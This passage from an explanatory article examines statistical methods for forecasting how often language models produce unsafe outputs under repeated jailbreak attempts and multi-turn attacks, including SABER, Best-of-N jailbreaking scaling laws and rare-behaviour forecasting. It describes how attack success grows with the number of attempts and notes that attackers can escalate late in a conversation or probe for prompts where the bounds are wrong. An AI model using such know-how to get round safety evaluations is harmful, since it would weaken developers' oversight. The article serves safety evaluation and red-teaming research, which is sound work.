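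The online setting would still suit a company that monitors a deployed agent. Lotan and colleagues describe an organisation that resumes some of its employees' unfinished tasks in a sandbox, where they can't affect real systems, to find out how long the agent would have taken. A safety team could do the same with conversations that ended without an unsafe output, although it would need something to simulate the user.

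### Which prompts the guarantee covers

Coverage of 90 per cent is an average over all prompts. Each prompt's bound could have a 90 per cent chance of holding, or the bounds could always hold for nine-tenths of the prompts and always fail for the rest, which could be the requests about weapons.

Davidov and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against selecting prompts with especially low or high bounds and assuming that the 90 per cent coverage still holds for them. But this warning conflicts with their proposal to treat a low bound as a sign that a prompt needs stricter checks. Suppose an operator relaxes the checks on all prompts with bounds above 1,000 attempts, and these make up 20 per cent of the total. If all the wrong bounds are in this group, half of its prompts will fail before their bounds, even though overall coverage is exactly 90 per cent. Bounds can still help rank prompts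 by risk, but the operator would have to measure coverage in the selected group separately.

The guarantee also requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. Davidov and colleagues note that this assumption can fail even in ordinary use, as people's habits change. It will almost certainly fail with attackers, because they search for prompts on which the model does badly. An attacker who could query the bounds might also look for prompts where the bounds are wrong. Lotan and colleagues' online updates can follow gradual changes, but their guarantee is also an average, taken over the whole stream of tasks, so cautious bounds can offset a run of badly wrong ones before or after them.

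Both methods treat the judge's labels as correct. If Detoxify wrongly flagged one safe completion in a thousand, independently each time, a prompt that never produced anything toxic would have a 90 per cent bound of 106 attempts, however good the prediction model was. If the judge instead missed half of all unsafe outputs, at random, the recorded failure times would roughly double when failures are rare, and the calibrated bounds would be about twice as long as they should be. Davidov and colleagues used a classifier because people could not have labelled millions of completions, and they suggest checking the bounds against human labels in future work. An evaluator could do this on a small random sample, as long as it includes completions that the classifier called safe.

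The maximum M limits how much we can learn from the bounds about a well-defended model. If nearly every prompt would take tens of thousands of attempts to produce an unsafe output and M is 2,000, nearly every bound will be close to 2,000. These bounds are valid, but they can't distinguish a prompt that fails once in a hundred thousand attempts on average from one that fails once in a million. Raising M to 105,000 would allow larger bounds, but at an average budget of 1,000 responses per prompt the largest weight could then reach 105, and with 20,000 calibration prompts the guarantee would be vacuous.

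## Estimating failure beyond the longest budget tested

If every conversation in a test stops by turn ten, the records are consistent with any failure curve from turn eleven onwards, and reweighting them can't rule any out. To estimate the failure rate at turn thirty, an evaluator has to assume something about the hazard after turn ten, and the estimate depends on that assumption.

The evaluator can check such an assumption only by running some tests beyond the largest budget used to make the prediction. Researchers have mostly done this with repeated attempts in new conversations, because a thousand short attempts are much easier to run than a thousand-turn conversation.

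### What zero failures rule out

Suppose a model gives ten safe replies to the same prompt, each in a new conversation. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance p of failing, the chance of ten safe replies is (1 − p)^10. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259.

The evaluator can therefore rule out only a risk above 26 per cent per attempt. At a risk of 26 per cent, ten more attempts would produce at least one failure 95 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a failure in the next ten attempts is below 5 per cent, the evaluator would need about 585 safe replies in a row.

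If all n attempts are safe, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the probability of failure per attempt is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 3 per cent for 100 safe attempts and 0.3 per cent for 1,000. For ten, it gives 30 per cent, slightly above the exact limit of 26 per cent.

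The calculation requires that every attempt has the same risk and that no attempt affects another. If the system returns a stored answer each time, replies after the first add no information. Ten refusals in one conversation may also provide little more information than one if the model is repeating itself.

Pooling attempts on different prompts requires an assumption about how much their risks differ. If 100 randomly chosen prompts each produce ten safe replies, and all prompts carry the same risk, these count as 1,000 attempts and the upper limit on that risk is 0.3 per cent. But if 3 per cent of all prompts always fail and the rest never do, a random sample of 100 would miss every bad prompt about 5 per cent of the time, however often the evaluator repeated each one. Without an assumption about how much prompts differ, the upper limit on the average risk is therefore 3 per cent, the same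 as for a single attempt per prompt.

### Extending a constant hazard

The simplest extrapolation takes the average hazard so far and applies it to later turns. This goes wrong for the earlier mixture of prompts, in which 20 per cent have a 30 per cent risk at every turn and 80 per cent have a 1 per cent risk. The failure rate by turn ten is

F(10) = 0.2 × (1 − 0.7^10) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.99^10) = 27 per cent.

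A constant hazard of 3.1 per cent per turn would give the same ten-turn rate, and it predicts that 96 per cent of conversations will fail by turn 100. The true figure is 71 per cent. The extrapolation is too high because nearly all the risky prompts have failed by turn ten, and it applies their risk to the safer ones that remain.

When each prompt has its own fixed risk p of failure per turn, extrapolating from 10 turns to 100 with a constant hazard can overstate the failure rate but not understate it. The true survival at turn 100 is the average of (1 − p)^100 over all prompts. The constant-hazard prediction averages (1 − p)^10 over all prompts and raises the result to the tenth power. An average of tenth powers is never smaller than the tenth power of the average, so the predicted survival is never higher than the true survival.

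Using only the latest hazard works better here. The hazard at turn ten is 1.3 per cent, which gives a prediction of 78 per cent. But in a test of 100 conversations, about 74 would reach turn ten and about one of them would fail there, so the evaluator would be extrapolating ninety turns from a single failure.

If the risk rises late in a conversation, assuming a constant hazard understates the later failure rate. Suppose the hazard is 1 per cent per turn for the first ten turns, while the attacker makes harmless conversation, and 5 per cent per turn from turn eleven. The failure rate by turn ten is 9.6 per cent. Extrapolating from those ten turns at a constant hazard gives 26 per cent by turn thirty, but the true rate is 68 per cent.

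### The Beta model and SABER

A better model for repeated attempts allows the risk to vary between prompts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each prompt has a fixed risk p and that these risks follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between zero and one, with a density proportional to

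p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1).

The average risk is α/(α + β). A small α means that many prompts have risks very close to zero.

Each safe reply makes it more likely that the prompt is one of the safer ones. By Bayes' rule, a safe reply multiplies the density by 1 − p, which has the same effect as adding 1 to β. Among prompts that have survived t − 1 attempts, the risks therefore follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β + t − 1. The hazard is the mean of that distribution:

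h(t) = α / (α + β + t − 1).

After many attempts the hazard is close to α/t. Adding up these hazards over N attempts gives roughly α × ln N, and the logarithm of the survival curve is roughly minus that sum. So

S(N) ≈ K × N^(−α),

where K depends on α and β but not on N. This is a power law: multiplying the number of attempts by ten always multiplies the surviving share by the same factor. If α is 0.4, the factor is 10^(−0.4), or 0.40. If 30 per cent of prompts survive 100 attempts, about 12 per cent should survive 1,000.

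Feng and colleagues call their method SABER. It estimates α from the number of failures on each prompt, then scales up the failure rate observed at the small budget, as in this example. They tested it on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two judges, which makes twelve combinations. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the attack success rate (ASR) at 1,000. Four of the twelve results were:

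| Attack | Model | Judge | Actual ASR at 1,000 | SABER | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text augmentation | GPT-4.1 mini | LLM Classifier | 88.6% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Text augmentation | Llama 3.1 8B | LLM Classifier | 88.0% | 88.9% | 65.4% |
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1 mini | HarmBench Classifier | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench Classifier | 98.7% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

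Over all twelve, SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve published errors average 1.66.)

The baseline treats the share of attempts that failed on each request as that request's true risk, so a request with no failures in 100 attempts is given zero risk however many more attempts are made. This is the stopped-as-safe assumption again, and almost any model that lets such requests fail later would improve on it. SABER also did better than a straight line fitted to the observed failure rates on logarithmic axes, which is a more demanding comparison.

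SABER's predictions were too low in nine of the twelve cases and too high in two. Its errors look smaller in percentage points than as a share of the surviving requests. In the table's last row, it was off by only 2.3 points, but it predicted that 3.6 per cent of requests would survive, nearly three times the 1.3 per cent that did.

The formula in Feng and colleagues' paper implies that risk grows slowly with the number of attempts when α is small. Halving the surviving share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is 5.7 times as many if α is 0.4 and 32 times if it is 0.2. This contradicts the paper's remark that a small α means risk grows quickly.

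The number of attempts can vary by problem, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits the same kind of model to such data. The method also works on records that stop at the first failure. The probability that the first failure comes at attempt t is p × (1 − p)^(t − 1), which is proportional, as a function of p, to the probability of one failure in t attempts. Stopping after repeated refusals doesn't bias the fit either, as long as the attempts are independent and the Beta distribution is right.

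If the distribution is wrong, the extrapolation can be far off. Here are the predictions for the mixture of risky and safe prompts, using only its first ten turns:

| Assumption about later turns | Predicted failure rate by turn 100 |
| --- | --- |
| The average hazard so far continues | 96% |
| The hazard at turn ten continues | 78% |
| Risks follow a Beta distribution matched to F(1) and F(10) | 50% |
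| True rate | 71% |

The Beta model predicts too few failures because it includes prompts with risks arbitrarily close to zero, whereas no prompt in the mixture has a risk below 1 per cent.

### Power laws and exponential decay

Researchers observed the power law before they could explain it. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 harmful requests. This attack is labelled BoN in later comparisons. They plotted −log(ASR) against the number of attempts on logarithmic axes and got nearly straight lines for many models. When the ASR is close to 100 per cent, −log(ASR) nearly equals the surviving share, so this result agrees with the Beta model.

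They then fitted the line to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the ASR at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR.

The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened misleadingly after many attempts. Human reviewers had overturned some of the failures reported by the automated judge, but nobody had resumed those runs. Anyone extrapolating from these curves would have concluded that some requests were immune.

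The chance that a single prompt with risk p per attempt survives k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, but the average over many prompts can follow a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that this happens with exponent b only if the density of risks near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), as it is for a Beta distribution with α = b. There must be enough very safe prompts that some still survive after many attempts and slow the average's decline. They found no such group for Llama 3 8B, whose failure rate had risen faster than a power law until the attack had succeeded on every prompt within the budget.

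Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derived a formula that covers both patterns:

S(k) ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

Here C and ν describe the power law, and μ depends on the safest prompts. If some prompts have risks arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest prompt has a 1 per cent risk per attempt, μ is about 0.01 and the surviving share eventually falls exponentially. This exponential factor is hard to see in a short test because it lowers the surviving share by only about 10 per cent over ten attempts, but over 1,000 attempts it lowers the share more than 20,000-fold.

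In an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Halder and colleagues explain that a strong attack can raise the risk of every prompt, including the safest, and so switch a model from the power law to the exponential pattern. Under attack, a model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to a power law, while the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B failed faster. They describe the agreement between their theory and experiments as qualitative. Judge errors alone could also produce an exponential pattern. If the judge wrongly flags one safe response in a thousand, every prompt has a recorded risk of at least 0.1 per cent, even if the model would never truly fail on some prompts.

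In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both patterns. A power law has a constant exponent, but in Biroli's data the exponent rose from 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. Biroli instead models the logarithm of the risk as roughly a bell curve, which leaves fewer extremely safe prompts than a Beta distribution does.

Biroli attributes the exponential decay to the size of the test set. Any fixed set of prompts has one that is hardest to break. Once the attack has succeeded on nearly all the others, the decay depends only on this prompt, whose chance of surviving falls exponentially with further attempts. When Biroli drew random subsets of the prompts, the exponential decay began later for larger subsets. If the decay came from a minimum risk shared by all prompts, adding prompts should not keep delaying it.

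Each explanation could be right for different attacks. Halder and colleagues used optimised attacks that may raise every prompt's risk, while Biroli mostly added random noise to the model's inputs. Exponential decay may be real on a benchmark of 400 prompts, but a developer who uses it to predict failures on the next 10,000 may overestimate their risk.

Biroli tested predictions on two Qwen2.5 models with 400 prompts. Using 100 variations of each prompt, Biroli's model predicted the surviving share out to 10,000 attempts and was typically off by a factor of 1.2. The Beta model was typically off by a factor of 1.7 on the smaller Qwen model and almost 2 on the larger one. Biroli's model was still more accurate under a stricter judge, which matters because a human audit found that only 14 per cent of the responses the main judge flagged for the smaller model were harmful.

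The result is less useful for saving money than it sounds. Biroli generated 300 responses to each variation, or 30,000 per prompt, to predict what would happen in 10,000 attempts. On the smaller model, the two forecasts also diverged only when fewer than 0.1 per cent of prompts survived, which is less than half a prompt out of 400.

### Forecasting rare failures across more prompts

A test can also miss failures because it has too few prompts, even if each gets the right number of attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst behaviour in up to 90,000.

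In addition to using observed failures, they calculated the probability that the model would produce a specified harmful output for each query. Two queries that both get a safe reply can differ greatly in this probability, so a test with no failures still provides information about risk. This method requires either access to the model's output probabilities or many repeated samples.

The forecast converts each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p). It then fits a straight line to the ten riskiest queries, relating each one's score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line to a share of one in 90,000 gives the expected probability for the riskiest of 90,000 queries. The baseline is a log-normal model fitted to all the queries. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a prediction was off by a factor of ten.

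| Quantity forecast | Average error, top-ten method | Average error, baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest probability for any one query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

(The last row is for tests of 1,000 queries, with forecasts for up to 500,000.)

The method clearly beats the baseline, but its average error is still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of fifty. Jones and colleagues also report that 72 per cent of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because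 they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The results were better in a smaller test that sampled real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any response containing a key piece of harmful information as a failure. The average error for the riskiest query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. The forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether any query would have a failure probability above 50 per cent.

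All these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so they don't cover attackers who adapt to the model's responses. They also predict the effect of more queries, not of longer conversations.

### From separate attempts to turns in one conversation

The Beta model and the power laws assume that a prompt's risk is the same at every attempt, so their derivations don't hold within a single conversation, where earlier messages can change the risk of the next reply. A Beta model fitted to the first ten turns of an increasingly dangerous conversation would underestimate later failures, because fixed risks can't produce a rising hazard. Biroli excludes adaptive attacks such as PAIR, even though these normally start afresh with each call.

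*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) cites earlier work which found that multi-turn attacks are largely equivalent to repeated sampling. If so, extrapolating from earlier turns to later ones might work reasonably well for those attacks. But similar success rates within a tested budget don't show that the hazard keeps the same shape beyond it. The apparent rise in Li and colleagues' data is a reason for caution, although they studied models abandoning correct answers rather than producing unsafe outputs.

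An evaluator can still apply these models to conversations by treating each whole conversation as one attempt. Suppose the evaluator runs the same ten-turn attack 100 times on each request, starting from scratch each time. Every run has some fixed chance of producing a failure by turn ten, so the evaluator can use SABER to predict the failure rate over 1,000 such conversations. The prediction does not cover failures after turn ten.

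A model of how failure risk changes over conversation turns needs to be tested separately on longer conversations. One useful check is to fit the model to the first five turns and predict failures in turns six to ten. A model that fails this check is unlikely to do better at later turns. Passing it is weaker evidence that the model's predictions will hold at turn thirty, especially if the attacker would change tactics in a longer conversation.

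### Prompts that never fail

Under the Beta model every prompt eventually fails, because no prompt has a risk of exactly zero. This may be wrong if, for example, a filter blocks certain requests every time. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of prompts never fails and the risks of the rest follow a Beta distribution:

F(N) ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − K × N^(−α)).

A model can assume that a fraction π of test cases will never fail, however large the budget. The failure rate then levels off at 1 − π instead of 100 per cent. Medical statisticians use similar models, called cure models, when some patients will never relapse.

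π is difficult to estimate. Suppose 70 per cent of prompts have a 30 per cent risk of failure per attempt. In one model the remaining prompts never fail, and in another they have a 0.1 per cent risk per attempt.

| Attempts | Failure rate if 30% of prompts never fail | Failure rate if their risk is 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 68.0% | 68.3% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 72.9% |
| 10,000 | 70.0% | Almost 100% |

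With 1,000 prompts and ten attempts each, the failure rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the evaluator could not detect a difference of 0.3 points. A larger sample would distinguish these two models, but it would not identify π in general. With ten attempts per prompt, the evaluator can learn at most the averages of (1 − p), (1 − p)^2 and so on through (1 − p)^10. Distributions of risk can match on all ten averages and still differ in the share of prompts with exactly zero risk. The evaluator can get a single estimate of π only by assuming a particular distribution for the prompts with nonzero risk.

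A curve that levels off also doesn't necessarily show that some requests would never fail. Wang and colleagues found that attack scores rise quickly with computation and then flatten, and they fitted a curve with a ceiling. But their "ASR" is the judge's average score on a scale from 1 to 10, not the share of requests with a failure. A ceiling on that score could mean that some requests never fail, or that most fail with only moderately harmful responses.

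Longer runs can at least show how high the remaining risks could be. Under the stricter labels in Biroli's tests, up to 43 of the 400 prompts survived all 10,000 attempts. The rule of three puts the upper limit on each surviving prompt's risk at about 0.03 per cent per attempt. At that risk, a further 20,000 attempts would almost certainly produce a failure. But the risk could also be zero, so the share of the 400 prompts that would never fail could be anywhere from zero to about 11 per cent.
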